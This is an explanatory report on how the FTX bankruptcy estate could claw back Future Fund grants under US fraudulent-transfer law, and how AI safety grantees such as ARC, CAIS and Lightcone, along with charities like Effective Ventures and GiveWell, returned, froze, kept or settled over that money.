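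Section 548 applies to payments made in the two years before the bankruptcy filing. FTX and its affiliates filed on 11 and 14 November 2022, according to Digital Money Box's *FTX Ramps Up Restitution Efforts, Subpoenas AI Firm CAIS Over $6.5M Investment*. The two-year period therefore began in mid-November 2020 and includes every payment the Future Fund made.

An estate can use state law to recover older payments. Section 544 of the U.S. Code's bankruptcy title (*Trustee as lien creditor and as successor to certain creditors and purchasers*) lets it undo any payment that an unsecured creditor of the company could have undone under other applicable law. Most states have similar statutes on fraudulent transfers, often with a four-year limit. In the Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Equip. Acquisition Res., Inc* (2014), a bankrupt company wanted nine tax payments back from the federal government.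 It could use section 548 for eight of them but needed Illinois law for the ninth. The government pleaded sovereign immunity on the ninth, a defence that a private nonprofit doesn't have.

Delaware, where FTX filed, also has a four-year limit. In another case before the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware, a trustee tried to get around the limit by standing in for the Internal Revenue Service, to which the bankrupt companies owed payroll taxes. FTX's estate had little need for this approach, because a four-year period covers the exchange's entire existence before bankruptcy.

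### Why a plain gift is usually not a preference

Section 547 covers preferences, which are payments that favour one existing creditor over the others. Suppose a company has $500 and owes $100 to each of ten suppliers. If it pays one supplier in full the week before it files, the other nine share $400 and get about 44 cents on the dollar. Without that payment, all ten would have received 50 cents. The estate can take back the $100 and share it out without having to show that anyone meant harm.

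The usual period for preferences is 90 days before filing, or a year if the recipient was an insider such as a director. For the FTX companies that filed first, the 90 days began on about 13 August 2022. But a preference has to be a payment toward an earlier debt, and a donor normally owes a charity nothing before making a gift.

A grant paid in instalments is harder to classify. If the Future Fund had signed a binding promise in April and paid the second half in September, the estate could argue that the September payment settled a debt and was therefore a preference. Treating the payment as settling a debt could also help the grantee, because paying off a debt counts as "value" under section 548 and could defeat a claim of constructive fraud. But section 548 also lets the estate cancel obligations that a company took on for too little in return, so the estate could attack the April promise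 itself.

### Why charities are exposed

Section 548 defines "value" as property, or paying off or securing a debt. A charity that receives $200,000 and does $200,000 worth of excellent research has usually given the donor neither, so although the public may benefit, the donor's creditors get nothing they can sell.

A grantee would have a weak legal defense if it argued that FTX's foundation wanted research on AI risk and received it. That reasonably describes why people give to charity, but as a defense it would protect almost any gift, however insolvent the giver. A grantee might do better to argue that the grants brought the exchange good publicity. However, in a lawsuit against the FTX Foundation and Latona, a life-science fund, the estate's lawyers called the donations at issue a matter of Bankman-Fried's "personal aggrandizement", according to The Block's *FTX administrators file to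 recover $71M from its philanthropic and life science*. If the gifts improved only his reputation, the companies received nothing for them.

Congress has protected some donations, but not in a way that helps recipients of FTX grants. In the 1990s, trustees were suing churches for money that bankrupt members had donated, and courts disagreed about whether religious-freedom law barred these suits. Congress responded with the *Religious Liberty and Charitable Donation Protection Act of 1998*, which prevents an estate from using constructive fraud to recover a donation to a qualifying charity if the donation was no more than 15 percent of the donor's gross income for the year, or if it was larger but consistent with the donor's past giving. Pryor (1998), in *Tension Between the Trustee and the Tithe*, explained that Congress also had to amend section 544 because trustees could otherwise have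 pursued the same donations through state law.

The exception applies only to a contribution "made by a natural person". FTX and Alameda were companies, so their gifts weren't protected, whatever share of their income they gave. As Pryor noted, the exception also doesn't cover actual fraud, so even an individual's gift is recoverable if the donor made it to cheat creditors. It covers only gifts to certain recipients, essentially US charities and public bodies, so an individual researcher with a regrant wouldn't have qualified even if the donor had been a person.

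### Why it mattered which FTX entity paid

To recover a gift, the estate has to undo a payment by a particular bankrupt company, and constructive fraud depends on that company's finances on the day of the payment. Grantees tended to think of "FTX" as one donor, and would have had to check their bank records to see who had sent the money.

If Alameda or an FTX company paid the grantee directly, the grantee was the first recipient. Its main defence was then section 548(c), which lets someone who received money in good faith keep as much of it as they gave the company value for. A group that received $100,000 and supplied FTX with a report worth $30,000 could perhaps keep $30,000, but a group that had only received a gift could keep nothing under this section, even if it had acted in good faith.

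If the money went through the FTX Foundation, the estate could treat the foundation as the first recipient and the grantee as a later one. It would have to undo the company's payment to the foundation and then follow that money to the grantee. Section 550(b), which FindLaw reproduces, lets later recipients keep money they took for value, in good faith, and without knowing that the estate could undo the original payment. The value requirement is still a grantee's weak point, because it gave the foundation no more value than it would have given Alameda.

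How the money reached a charity mattered most when the gift came from honest wages. Suppose an FTX engineer who knew nothing of the fraud donated $10,000 of their salary. The engineer gave value by working, and section 550(b) also protects anyone who later receives the money from such a person in good faith, even if they give nothing in return. The charity could therefore keep the $10,000. It could not count on keeping a gift from an executive who had taken part in the fraud, because that executive didn't receive the money in good faith.

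### Costs and deadlines

Even a strong legal claim may not be worth pursuing. The court-appointed examiner's report, *Report of Robert J. Cleary, Examiner* (Cleary, 2024), describes how FTX's lawyers at Sullivan & Cromwell worked through a list of more than 1,200 charitable donations in groups, starting with the largest. They concluded that recovering the smallest would cost more than it brought in. That was good news for most of the Future Fund's regrantees, whose grants were usually small.

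The estate also had a deadline to sue. Section 546(a) of the U.S. Bankruptcy Code generally allows two years from the "order for relief", or until the case closes if that comes sooner. When a company files for its own bankruptcy, the filing counts as the order, so FTX's deadline fell in mid-November 2024. The appointment of a trustee can add time, but FTX's management ran the case without one. Once a court has avoided a payment, the estate has at most one year under section 550 to sue to collect the money.

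The estate can challenge payments made in the two years before November 2022 (the look-back period), and the deadline for doing so is November 2024.

The estate's deadline to sue keeps running through demand letters and friendly negotiations unless the grantee signs a tolling agreement, which pauses the deadline. A grantee might sign because the estate would otherwise have to sue immediately to protect its claim, which would be public and expensive for both of them. By signing, the grantee gives up the chance to avoid repayment by waiting out the original deadline.

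Courts sometimes extend a trustee's two-year deadline for suing, even without the recipient's consent. Lawyers call this equitable tolling. The American Bankruptcy Institute lists a Ninth Circuit case, *Milby v. Templeton*, in which the court allowed an extension even though the trustee had waited a year after discovering the transfers. It also lists *Rentas v. TRM LLC*, in which a court dismissed a trustee's suit because it came after the two years. Grantees abroad were less certain of their deadline because a claim under their own country's law could have a later one, though few estates would hire foreign lawyers to recover a modest grant.

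### The claim a grantee may gain by paying

A recipient that returns money may become a creditor of the estate. Section 502(h) treats a claim that arises from the recovery as though it had existed before the bankruptcy, so the recipient can seek payment alongside the other creditors. This could have been unusually valuable in FTX's case, because the 2024 reorganization plan forecast that ordinary unsecured creditors would receive more than they were owed. A grantee that returned $1 million and had such a claim might eventually have received it all back.

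However, section 502(h) seems to restore an old debt rather than create a new one. In a 2008 Ninth Circuit case, a trustee recovered $34,000 that a bankrupt man named Laizure had paid to a creditor, Busseto. Laizure had owed Busseto the money before he paid it, so Busseto's claim revived when it gave the money back. A charity that received a gift has no earlier debt to revive.

A grantee's position is closer to that of the barrel seller in *In re Walldesign, Inc* (2018), decided by the Ninth Circuit Bankruptcy Appellate Panel. The owner of a construction company used a company cheque for $5,928.66 to buy oak barrels for his family's vineyard. After the company went bankrupt, the seller had to repay the money and then filed a claim for the same amount. The judges rejected the claim. The company had received nothing because the barrels had gone to the vineyard, and repaying the money didn't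 count as giving the company value.

The decision is unpublished and is not binding precedent, and FTX's case was in a different circuit. But the panel relied on earlier New York bankruptcy decisions that reached the same conclusion, and its reasoning applies to a donation at least as well as to a barrel. A grantee would have been unwise to count on getting its money back this way.

A grantee might also have had claims against FTX, such as for coins it kept on the exchange. Under section 502(d), the court must reject those claims until the grantee has paid whatever it owes under the avoidance rules. A claim for the unpaid half of a promised grant could also fail because, under the U.S. Code's *Allowance of claims or interests*, the court rejects a disputed claim if the underlying promise is unenforceable, and courts often won't enforce a bare promise to make a gift.

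A settlement can end these arguments by having the grantee waive any claim under section 502(h) and the estate waive the rest of its demand. How much the grantee gives up depends on whether it had a claim. A grantee that returned a simple gift may give up very little, while one that returned a payment on a genuine debt could give up a claim worth as much as the payment.

### An invented case

Suppose an FTX company gives a US nonprofit $1 million in May 2022. By November, the nonprofit has spent $600,000 on salaries, rent and computing, and has passed $100,000 on to an independent researcher. The remaining $300,000 is in the bank.

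The May 2022 grant falls within the two-year look-back but well before the 90-day period for preferences, so the estate relies on section 548. It can ask the nonprofit for the full $1 million, because section 550 lets a court order repayment of the value of what the recipient received, even if the nonprofit no longer has the money. The Code gives a good-faith recipient some credit for improving property it has to return, such as by repairing a building, but not for paying salaries.

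| Who has received the money | Amount | Most the estate could ask for | Main defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nonprofit | $1 million | $1 million | Weak, unless it gave the FTX company something of value |
| Its staff, landlord and suppliers | $600,000 | Their own payments | Strong, because they worked or supplied something in good faith |
| The researcher | $100,000 | $100,000 | Strong if the money paid for agreed work, weak if it was a gift |

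Section 550(d) allows the estate only a "single satisfaction", so it can't collect more than $1 million in total. Passing money on doesn't release the nonprofit. When FTX invited recipients to return payments voluntarily, it warned that giving the same amount to a third party, including a charity, wouldn't prevent a claim against the recipient or the third party. *New Appeals Court Ruling on the Scope of Subsequent Transferee Liability* (Lowenthal, 2020) gives the same basic example of a third party who can be liable after receiving cash from the first recipient. The nonprofit would be in a better position if it had only held the $100,000 on FTX's instructions and had no say over its use, since courts often treat such a go-between as a conduit and not as a recipient.

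Now suppose both sides think the estate has an 80 percent chance of winning. A lawsuit would cost each of them $100,000. The nonprofit could pay at most $500,000 on top of its legal fees before it had to close, using the $300,000 in the bank and $200,000 from new donors. The expected results of going to court are:

Estate's gain: 0.8 × $500,000 − $100,000 = $300,000

Nonprofit's cost: 0.8 × $500,000 + $100,000 = $500,000

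Any settlement between $300,000 and $500,000 is better for both sides than a lawsuit, even though the estate has a strong claim to the whole million. If the nonprofit could pay in full, the range would rise to between $700,000 and $900,000. If the grant had been only $50,000, the estate could expect to lose $60,000 by suing, so the nonprofit could reasonably doubt that the estate would sue. A nonprofit with a weak case has another reason to settle early, because FTX said it would seek interest from the day it filed a lawsuit.

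The nonprofit also needs the settlement to cover the researcher. If the nonprofit pays $400,000 and the estate releases only the nonprofit, the estate has still not recovered the full million, so it could ask the researcher for the $100,000.

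## Organizations that chose to give the money back

Some grantees decided to return their money before the FTX estate demanded it. In late 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) said that its $1.25 million from the FTX Foundation "morally (if not legally)" belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. ARC promised to return the full amount, and not to spend the money until it was clear how to return it responsibly. It hadn't spent most of the grant, which suggests that it had spent some and was probably promising to return more than was left.

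ARC called the decision "particularly straightforward" because most of the money was still there and other supporters were happy to replace it. Open Philanthropy's grant of the same size was spread over two years. ARC thought the question was harder for organizations that had already spent their grants, especially on projects they would not have started without FTX, and for those less likely to be able to raise money. It did not claim that every grantee should return the money.

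When ARC promised to return its grant, it said it might reconsider if customers and creditors were unexpectedly made whole. ARC did return the grant, though it may have done so before FTX's 2024 plan forecast full repayment. In its 2024 update, ARC said it had deducted legal and administrative expenses but did not say how much, so the estate received somewhat less than $1.25 million.

### Money set aside, spent or given elsewhere

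ARC appears to be the only young safety organization that announced it would voluntarily return its FTX money. AI Safety Camp, a slightly older programme in which newcomers try out research in teams, froze $255,000 instead. Its organizers explained in a fundraising appeal, *Funding case AI Safety Camp*, that they were protecting themselves against a claim by the estate, and did not say that they owed the money to FTX's customers.

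The frozen money would have paid three people at the camp for a year. Without it, the operations coordinator had to leave, and the two remaining organizers ran the next edition as volunteers. They still had $99,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, but only for participants' stipends. In early 2023 they asked Open Philanthropy to replace the FTX money, and it declined. The frozen money could have paid for four bare-bones editions of the camp, at $58,000 each. It is unclear whether the camp eventually spent the FTX money or gave it up.

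Lightcone Infrastructure was less able to return its money. Oliver Habryka, who runs it, wrote that by the time of the bankruptcy Lightcone had spent its FTX money or committed it in contracts. It ran out of cash by early 2023 and stayed in the red until about the third quarter. He asked Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund for money to return to FTX's creditors. Open Philanthropy refused, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant barely covered Lightcone's existing debts. Habryka said he would likely have returned the money if Lightcone had been able to. He wrote this after the FTX estate had filed a complaint against Lightcone, so he had reason to present its choices favourably. But his account is consistent with the large debts on its parent organization's tax return.

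Individuals also tried to return money. *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (Howcroft, 2023) described a US student who was trying to return a grant of more than $150,000. In *FTX, Golden Geese, and the Widow's Mite*, a freelance researcher wrote about two grants totalling $33,000, a fifth of which was unspent when FTX failed. The researcher emailed the estate for months without getting an answer, and planned to give the money to Feeding America, a US hunger charity, if the estate still didn't reply. The researcher's grants were for finding and training research analysts, and the student's field is unclear, so neither case necessarily involved AI safety.

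| Recipient | Money at issue | What happened | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | $1.25 million | Paid the estate, less expenses | Returned |
| AI Safety Camp | $255,000 | Froze it in case of a claim | Set aside, outcome unknown |
| Lightcone | Its 2022 grants | Spent or committed them before the bankruptcy | Kept, with no cash to repay |
| Freelance researcher | About $6,600 | Offered it to the estate without success | Donation planned |
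| US student | More than $150,000 | Was trying to return it in April 2023 | Unknown |
| Apart Research, ALTER and AI Safety Support | $815,000 in listed awards | Made no known announcement | Unknown |

A grantee's silence is poor evidence of what it did or intended to do with the money. Mark Felger, a lawyer, told Howcroft that about a dozen people with grants of $100,000 to $2 million had contacted him. None of those he had spoken to had received a formal demand letter, and he expected many to "sit tight". Habryka interviewed several bankruptcy lawyers and recalled that they all advised him not to reply to the estate yet. He later considered that advice a mistake. A grantee that intended to return its money could have stayed silent because it received the same advice.

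Grantees had other reasons to wait. An FAQ on the EA Forum warned that anyone who returned money outside the proper legal channels might have to pay twice. Individuals also had to consider taxes. A commenter under *Process for returning FTX funds announced* suggested that a self-employed grantee who returned a 2022 grant in a later year might still owe Social Security and Medicare taxes on it.

Setting the money aside could be a step towards returning it, though a CoinDesk opinion piece (2023) called it depressing that people were discussing how to set it aside and not how to return it. The news organization ProPublica (2022) promised in December 2022 to return $1.6 million, the first part of a $5 million grant from the Bankman-Fried family's foundation. It waited until it was clear who should receive the money, and reached an agreement with the FTX companies eleven months later.

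Stanford University announced in September 2023 that it would return its FTX gifts "in their entirety". The estate put them at about $5.5 million (Pollard and Randles, 2023, *Stanford University will return ‘entirety’ of gifts alleged to total $5.5 million*). Stanford was already talking to the estate's lawyers by then, so its decision was less spontaneous than ARC's.

### Who could afford to return a grant

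The recipients that returned money could generally manage without it. ARC had other donors, and ProPublica said it would use other resources to continue the reporting its grant was meant to fund. The freelance researcher was used to dropping projects at short notice and kept savings for that reason. The researcher thought any praise should be for the earlier decisions that had made the money easy to give up.

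The returned grants are a misleading sample for judging how much grantees depended on FTX. Suppose ten organizations received grants, and five of them had other donors. If three of those five returned their money and nobody else did, a study of the returned grants would find no organization that had needed FTX, because it would leave out the five that relied on it most.

Some grantees could probably have afforded to return the money but thought they had no duty to, so not returning it doesn't prove that a grantee depended on FTX either.

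Returning the money may also cost a grantee very little. If another donor replaces the grant, that donor bears the cost and may have had other plans for the money.

### Whether grantees owed the money

The moral argument over returning grants began on the day FTX filed for bankruptcy. In *Under what conditions should FTX grantees voluntarily return their grants?*, posted on the EA Forum, sawyer (2022) asked whether it could be right to return a grant when the law didn't require it, and urged people to discuss this early because grantees would be tempted to rationalize keeping the money.

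*If you received FTX grant money you should return it*, a post by a self-described outsider to EA, argued that grantees should give back everything. It compared a grantee to someone who asks a running man for money and catches the wallet he throws. Seconds later, the wallet's owner comes around the corner and explains that the man has just robbed him. The person did nothing wrong by catching the wallet, but now knows who it belongs to.

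*The case for actively assisting FTX clawbacks* reached a similar conclusion about unspent money. It argued that without the grant, the money would have been in FTX's bank account on the day of the bankruptcy and gone to FTX's creditors, so it should go to them now. On this view, it doesn't matter how much good the grantee could do with the money, because people can't cooperate in a society where anyone may take property for a better cause.

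Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, thought grantees could keep money for work they had done or were still going to do. In *IMPCO, don't injure yourself by returning FTXFF money* (2022), written the day after the bankruptcy, he compared them to FTX's electricity company and to plumbers who had worked on its building, since nobody expects a plumber to return the fee after learning that the customer was a criminal. He thought grantees who could no longer do the work might return some of the money once it was clear that FTX's customers would get it, but could keep enough to cover a month's job search.

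Despite their tone, the two sides disagreed mainly about money that grantees had received but not yet spent. The wallet post demanded all of the money, but its writer conceded in the comments that asking people to return what they had already spent would be "asking too much". There was therefore little moral dispute about a grantee that had spent its whole grant before the bankruptcy, although the law might still require it to repay. A grantee still waiting for its money had nothing to return.

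Yudkowsky's comparison is convincing for a researcher's past salary, since the researcher gave up time that someone else might have paid for. It is weaker for a nonprofit's unspent balance, where a closer comparison would be an electricity company that FTX had paid a year in advance. Few people would think the company should keep the whole payment after FTX closed its offices.

The unspent part of a grant is not always obvious. A commenter under *The case for actively assisting FTX clawbacks* imagined an organization that had $3 million, received $1 million from FTX and then spent $2 million. None of the grant remains if the organization spent the FTX money first, but all of it remains if it spent its own money first. The commenter preferred to treat both sums as half spent, which leaves $500,000 to return. ARC avoided this problem by promising to return the full amount.

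Some grantees and their defenders appealed to the value of the work. One person in sawyer's thread argued that people doing important work should keep the money unless the law required them to return it, because returning it would do harm. A commenter under the wallet post asked whether anyone would say the same if FTX had funded opera singers. This seems a good test, because if the answer depends on the cause, then under this argument FTX's customers become involuntary donors to whatever the grantee considers important.

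Hardship is a better reason to keep a grant, because it applies to grantees in any field. One grantee in sawyer's thread was living on FTX money and had no job. A commenter under the wallet post asked whether an organization with ten researchers should fire everyone and go bankrupt to repay millions it had already spent. The post's writer insisted that grantees were "not victims at all". That is hard to accept in the case of Korbinian Kettnaker, who told Howcroft that he had started a doctorate at Cambridge expecting a $158,000 grant from the Future Fund, and who had to leave when the money never came.

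But the grantees' hardship doesn't reduce what FTX's customers lost. A commenter replying to Habryka pointed out that a charity in Lightcone's position had at least got some benefit for its mission from the money, while FTX's victims had got nothing. Another proposal in sawyer's thread was for large funders to repay the money on grantees' behalf. This would have helped both the customers and the grantees, but Open Philanthropy turned down the requests from Lightcone and AI Safety Camp.

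### After customers were due to be repaid

In November 2022 nobody could count on FTX's customers being repaid. A commenter in the clawbacks discussion cited a prediction market that implied customers would recover about 19 percent of their assets. The forecast of full repayment came in 2024, so it can't justify a decision to spend the money in 2022, although it could affect what a grantee did with whatever was left.

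An anonymous person involved with a grantee argued in *Organizations that return FTX funds may be eligible to become creditors* that late returns would no longer help customers, because any additional money would go to government fines if creditors were already going to receive everything FTX owed them. The freelance researcher replied to this kind of argument that customers had not really been made whole, because the plan valued their coins at the price on the day of the bankruptcy. A customer with $1,000 of bitcoin on that day might get $1,200, but by the time the researcher wrote, the same bitcoin would have cost about $6,000. This shows that customers still lost a great deal, but not that a late return would reach them.

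The researcher's main reason for giving up the money was that people have more reason to steal for a good cause if they see such causes benefit from theft. This reason didn't depend on who received the money, but it led the researcher to choose a hunger charity, because FTX had shown little interest in that cause. A commenter replied that one person's decision about a few thousand dollars wouldn't affect whether others steal, and that donating the money to any good cause was enough after the estate had ignored the offer.

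Yudkowsky had accepted the argument about incentives in 2022, calling it "a completely valid consideration". He still thought grantees with little money could leave repayment to someone richer. He suggested that the next EA billionaire might work out how much the Future Fund had spent, add interest and pay that sum to FTX's victims.

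## What the court record shows about demands and settlements

Most of the estate's dealings with grantees left no public record. The court got involved only when the estate needed a judge to order someone to hand over records, hear a lawsuit or approve a settlement, so the court record mainly covers large gifts and disputes. Two of the cases concern AI safety groups, one involving CAIS and the other CFAR and its project Lightcone. Two larger charities, Effective Ventures and GiveWell, also settled, and their terms show what the estate accepted from recipients that cooperated.

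### The Center for AI Safety

On 25 October 2023 the estate asked the Delaware bankruptcy court for permission to subpoena CAIS. Bloomberg Law reported that the estate wanted information about FTX's payments to CAIS and any contracts behind them. The estate said the payments, worth at least $6.5 million, were made between May and September 2022, and that its earlier requests for information had failed.

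At this point, the estate was asking for records, not money. Before deciding whether to sue, it needed to know which FTX company had sent each payment, whether CAIS had given anything in return and how much of the money was left. CAIS may have had an ordinary reason for not volunteering this information, since lawyers were telling other grantees to wait.

The motion doesn't show how the matter ended. The estate could have sued CAIS, settled with it, signed a tolling agreement or let the claim lapse. It seems unlikely that the estate just dropped the matter, because it pursued nonprofits that had received much less, and CAIS had $5.9 million in the bank at the end of 2022. But this is a guess based on how the estate treated other nonprofits, and a motion for records isn't evidence that CAIS paid anything.

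### The Center for Applied Rationality and Lightcone

On 13 May 2024, five FTX companies sued CFAR, two Lightcone companies and the FTX Foundation, according to PacerMonitor's copy of the court's list of filings, *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024). They sued under section 548, the fraudulent-transfer law. They probably included the foundation because some of the money had passed through its account.

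The estate sought about $4.9 million. Protos' *FTX chasing $5M spent on ‘right-wing’ conference venue* (2024) breaks this into a $2 million grant in March 2022 and 14 later transfers worth $2.9 million. It then adds a $1 million hotel deposit, for a total of $5.9 million, but this appears to count the deposit twice. The estate listed ten transfers on 3 October, which made up a $1.5 million grant, and payments on four other dates after March. If there was one payment on each of those dates, the 14 transfers already include the two halves of the deposit.

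| Date in 2022 | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March | $2 million | Grant |
| 8 July and 20 September | About $400,000 together | Probably grants |
| 13 July and 18 August | $1 million together | Hotel deposit |
| 3 October | $1.5 million | General support for Lightcone |
| Total | About $4.9 million | |

On this reading, the grants came to $3.9 million, which matches Habryka's figure of around $4 million and is almost twice the $2 million on the Future Fund's public list. If CFAR counted all of it as 2022 income, the FTX share of that income was about 33 percent rather than 17.

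#### The hotel and the deposit

The hotel was the Rose Garden Inn in Berkeley, which one of the Lightcone companies bought in November 2022 and turned into a conference campus called Lighthaven. The estate alleged "upon information and belief" that FTX money had helped pay for its purchase and renovation. Lawyers use that phrase for something they think is true but haven't been able to check in the other side's records. Habryka answered that "No FTX funds were used in the purchase of Lighthaven", in a statement Protos quoted.

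Habryka's account of the purchase itself is convincing. The estate's own complaint describes a $20 million loan from a company owned by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The loan covered the full $16.5 million purchase price and $3.5 million for renovation and repairs.

The source of the renovation money is less clear. Habryka wrote in a fundraising post, *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people* (2024), that the renovation cost about $6 million, so about $2.5 million must have come from somewhere other than the loan. CFAR's general funds were one possible source, and by October they included unrestricted FTX money. Habryka also wrote that FTX never gave money directly for Lighthaven but had encouraged Lightcone to "expand aggressively". A donor can influence a purchase this way without paying for it, because an organization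 that expects more grants will take on larger commitments.

The estate could ask for the value of the grants no matter how CFAR had spent them. The hotel still mattered in practice because creditors can sell a building, but can recover little of the money already paid out in salaries. The estate therefore had a reason to link the grants to the hotel, which Lightcone had a reason to dispute.

The two sides' accounts of the $1 million deposit are easier to reconcile. North Dimension, one of the FTX companies, wired two payments of $500,000 to a title company, which was to hold the money in escrow until the sale closed. The estate described the payments as a loan and said that FTX's records showed no repayment. Habryka replied that Lightcone had never held the money. He wrote that the title company was due to return it around the time the sale closed on 4 November, but FTX filed for bankruptcy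 a week later and the title company could not reach anyone using the contact details it had. According to Habryka, it asked Lightcone for help, and Lightcone passed on the details it knew.

If Habryka is right, FTX's records would show no repayment because the money was still with the title company. A commenter found it strange that a deposit could sit there for a year and a half when escrow in California usually takes a month or two. Habryka said he was also confused, and that Lightcone had tried to put the title company in touch with the estate.

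#### The rejected offer

The estate complained that CFAR ignored its messages for months in 2023 and replied only after the estate filed a motion for information that October, the same month as the motion about CAIS. Habryka confirmed that he had left some messages unanswered on legal advice.

Before the lawsuit, Lightcone offered the estate about $700,000 out of roughly $900,000 in assets and cash. Habryka said this was more than Lightcone had left when FTX collapsed, after spending and contracts. The estate rejected the offer without a counter-offer.

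His claim about how little was left is plausible but borderline, because the October grant of $1.5 million arrived only 39 days before the bankruptcy. CFAR's research spending averaged about $750,000 a month in 2022. At that rate, it would have spent almost $1 million of the grant by the bankruptcy and had a little over $500,000 left. This assumes that CFAR had already spent the earlier grants and was paying for everything with FTX money, which is the most favourable assumption for Lightcone.

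The offer was generous for an organization with $900,000, but it was only 18 percent of the grants. A commenter asked whether the offer would also have released CFAR and the company that owned the hotel. If so, Lightcone's lack of money was a poor argument for a low settlement, because the estate would also have given up its claims against those two organizations. Habryka said he couldn't answer without risking the confidentiality of his legal advice.

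The names in the lawsuit are confusing because Lightcone did its work as a project of CFAR, while the company called Lightcone Infrastructure, Inc. had never done anything. Habryka had set up that company for future projects and deposited $50 in its bank account. The estate could realistically collect only from CFAR or from the company that owned the hotel, and the hotel already had a large loan against it.

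#### The settlement

On 21 June 2024, CFAR and the Lightcone companies filed an agreement with the estate that gave them more time to respond to the complaint. The case was over by Lightcone's fundraiser late that year, in which Habryka reported a settlement of $1.7 million. He described this as around half of what FTX had given, and said Lightcone had spent another 15 percent on legal fees.

The $1.7 million settlement was 44 percent of the $3.9 million in grants, slightly less than "around half." With roughly $600,000 in legal fees, the dispute cost Lightcone about $2.3 million, or 59 percent of the grants. The estate got $1 million more than Lightcone had first offered, but had to pay its own lawyers out of the difference. If it also recovered the deposit from the title company, it collected $2.7 million of the $4.9 million it had claimed.

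Lightcone did not have $1.7 million, so Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's parent organization provided it, mostly as an advance on future donations. Tallinn expects to pay only half of each grant the fund's advisers recommend for Lightcone until he has withheld $1.29 million. Lightcone is therefore paying about three quarters of the settlement out of later donations, and the remaining $410,000 was in effect a gift.

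During Lightcone's fundraiser at the end of 2025, the Survival and Flourishing Fund offered to add 12.5 percent to other people's donations, half the rate Lightcone had applied for, because of the money Tallinn was still holding back. Lightcone said it would be close to receiving its grants in full again if it reached its fundraising target.

The lawsuit also took up time at Lightcone, which had a core team of seven. Habryka wrote that he had spent most of his energy for a year on the legal defence. He postponed a plan to start a research institute because Lightcone was an unsuitable place for it during the lawsuit.

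### Settlements that protected other recipients

Effective Ventures was an umbrella organization for EA projects, with one charity in the US and another in the UK. It received far more from FTX than any AI safety group did. In late 2023 the estate asked the court to approve a settlement in which the US charity would pay about $22.5 million, everything it had received from FTX in 2022. In exchange, the estate would give up its claims to another $2.7 million from 2018 and 2019.

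The UK charity settled separately for $4,246,503. The two charities paid $26,786,503 in total, which Effective Ventures said was all the money they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022.

A commenter on a post by Habryka had read the motion and suggested reasons for these terms. The commenter thought the US charity probably had no workable defence for the 2022 money. It had a better one for the 2018 payments, because they were made more than four years before FTX filed for bankruptcy and the estate would have had trouble showing that Alameda was already insolvent. The commenter also thought the charity might have expected to save money by going to court but wanted to avoid the publicity.

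The settlement mattered to people who had never dealt with FTX. About $750,000 of the money was for the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to individuals and small groups, including many in AI safety. Another $2.5 million was for the Atlas Fellowship, and most of the rest was for the Centre for Effective Altruism and Longview, which advises large donors. If Effective Ventures had paid a researcher's grant with FTX money, the estate might have asked the researcher to return it.

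Full repayment removed that risk, because the estate can't collect the same money twice.

The estate's lawyers told the court that suing many small recipients would have cost too much, and that these recipients might have had defences that Effective Ventures lacked. The lawyers were trying to persuade a judge to approve the settlement, so their remark about defences is weak evidence that they expected those defences to succeed. Their point about cost is more believable. The settlement did not help people whose grants had come directly from the Future Fund.

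Effective Ventures said that all the money for the settlements had come either from FTX or from donors who knew about this use and supported it. A representative added that new donations would not go towards the US settlement and that none of its projects would have to contribute. Habryka guessed that Open Philanthropy was paying. Whoever paid, Effective Ventures could settle a large claim without cutting its projects' budgets, which Lightcone couldn't do.

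GiveWell, which recommends charities mainly in global health, received $1.5 million of FTX money through the New Venture Fund. It passed all of it to its recommended charities in May 2022, six months before FTX failed. According to GiveWell's account of the settlement, the estate proposed that GiveWell and the New Venture Fund each repay half, less legal and administrative costs. GiveWell agreed and paid $625,000 in May 2024, the same month the estate sued CFAR.

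GiveWell's half of the $1.5 million was $750,000, and the deduction for costs was $125,000, a sixth of that half. GiveWell paid out of its unrestricted funds. In return, the estate could not bring claims against the charities that had received the $1.5 million. Some of those claims might have been harder for the charities to pay than for GiveWell.

Like Lightcone, GiveWell had already spent its grant money on charitable work. GiveWell cooperated with the estate and had money to pay with. It received a modest discount and avoided a lawsuit.

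| Recipient | FTX money | Paid to the estate | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective Ventures US | $22.5 million in 2022, plus $2.7 million in earlier years | $22.5 million | 100% of the 2022 money, 89% of the total |
| Effective Ventures UK | $4.2 million in 2022 | $4.2 million | 100% |
| Alignment Research Center | $1.25 million | $1.25 million less expenses | Somewhat under 100% |
| GiveWell | $1.5 million, through the New Venture Fund | $625,000 | 42% from GiveWell, or 83% in total if the New Venture Fund paid the same |
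| CFAR and Lightcone | $3.9 million in grants, plus the $1 million deposit | $1.7 million | 44% of the grants, or 35% of the whole claim |

The estate recovered the largest shares from organizations that could find the money, whether or not they had already spent the grants. Lightcone resisted the estate and paid the smallest share, but resisting did not necessarily work well. Its legal fees used up part of the saving, and the estate might have accepted the same amount earlier from an organization that answered its letters and had $1.7 million to offer.

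The table omits CAIS because the motion shows only what CAIS received. If CAIS settled at a rate between Lightcone's and Effective Ventures', it would have paid between $2.8 million and $6.5 million.

### After the November 2024 deadline

The estate filed many lawsuits shortly before its two-year deadline, including 23 on 8 November 2024, according to Fortune (2024). The defendants included Anthony Scaramucci's hedge fund, the exchange Crypto.com and FWD.US, a nonprofit political group founded by Mark Zuckerberg, which shows that nonprofits could also be sued.

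The deadline passed a few days later, and the estate appears not to have sought an extension. After that, a US grantee that had neither been sued nor signed a tolling agreement was probably safe, even if it had received a demand letter.

The passing of the deadline mattered most to grantees who had frozen their money, because they could now spend it with little fear of having to repay it. Whether they should keep it remained a moral question. After the deadline, one person with a small grant gave all of it to global health and cash-transfer charities.

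Outsiders can't easily tell which grantees are safe from a lawsuit, because a tolling agreement is a private contract. The trust that took over from the estate was still filing new cases in September 2025, when it sued a cryptocurrency mining company, according to Bloomberg Government's *FTX Trust Sues Crypto Miner Genesis Digital Over $1.15 Billion*. A tolling agreement could explain how it was able to sue ten months after the deadline, though other legal routes exist. A nonprofit that signed such an agreement and never settled might still face a claim. However, the $1.15 billion in the mining case is almost 300 times Lightcone's grants, so the case is weak evidence that the trust would sue charities.

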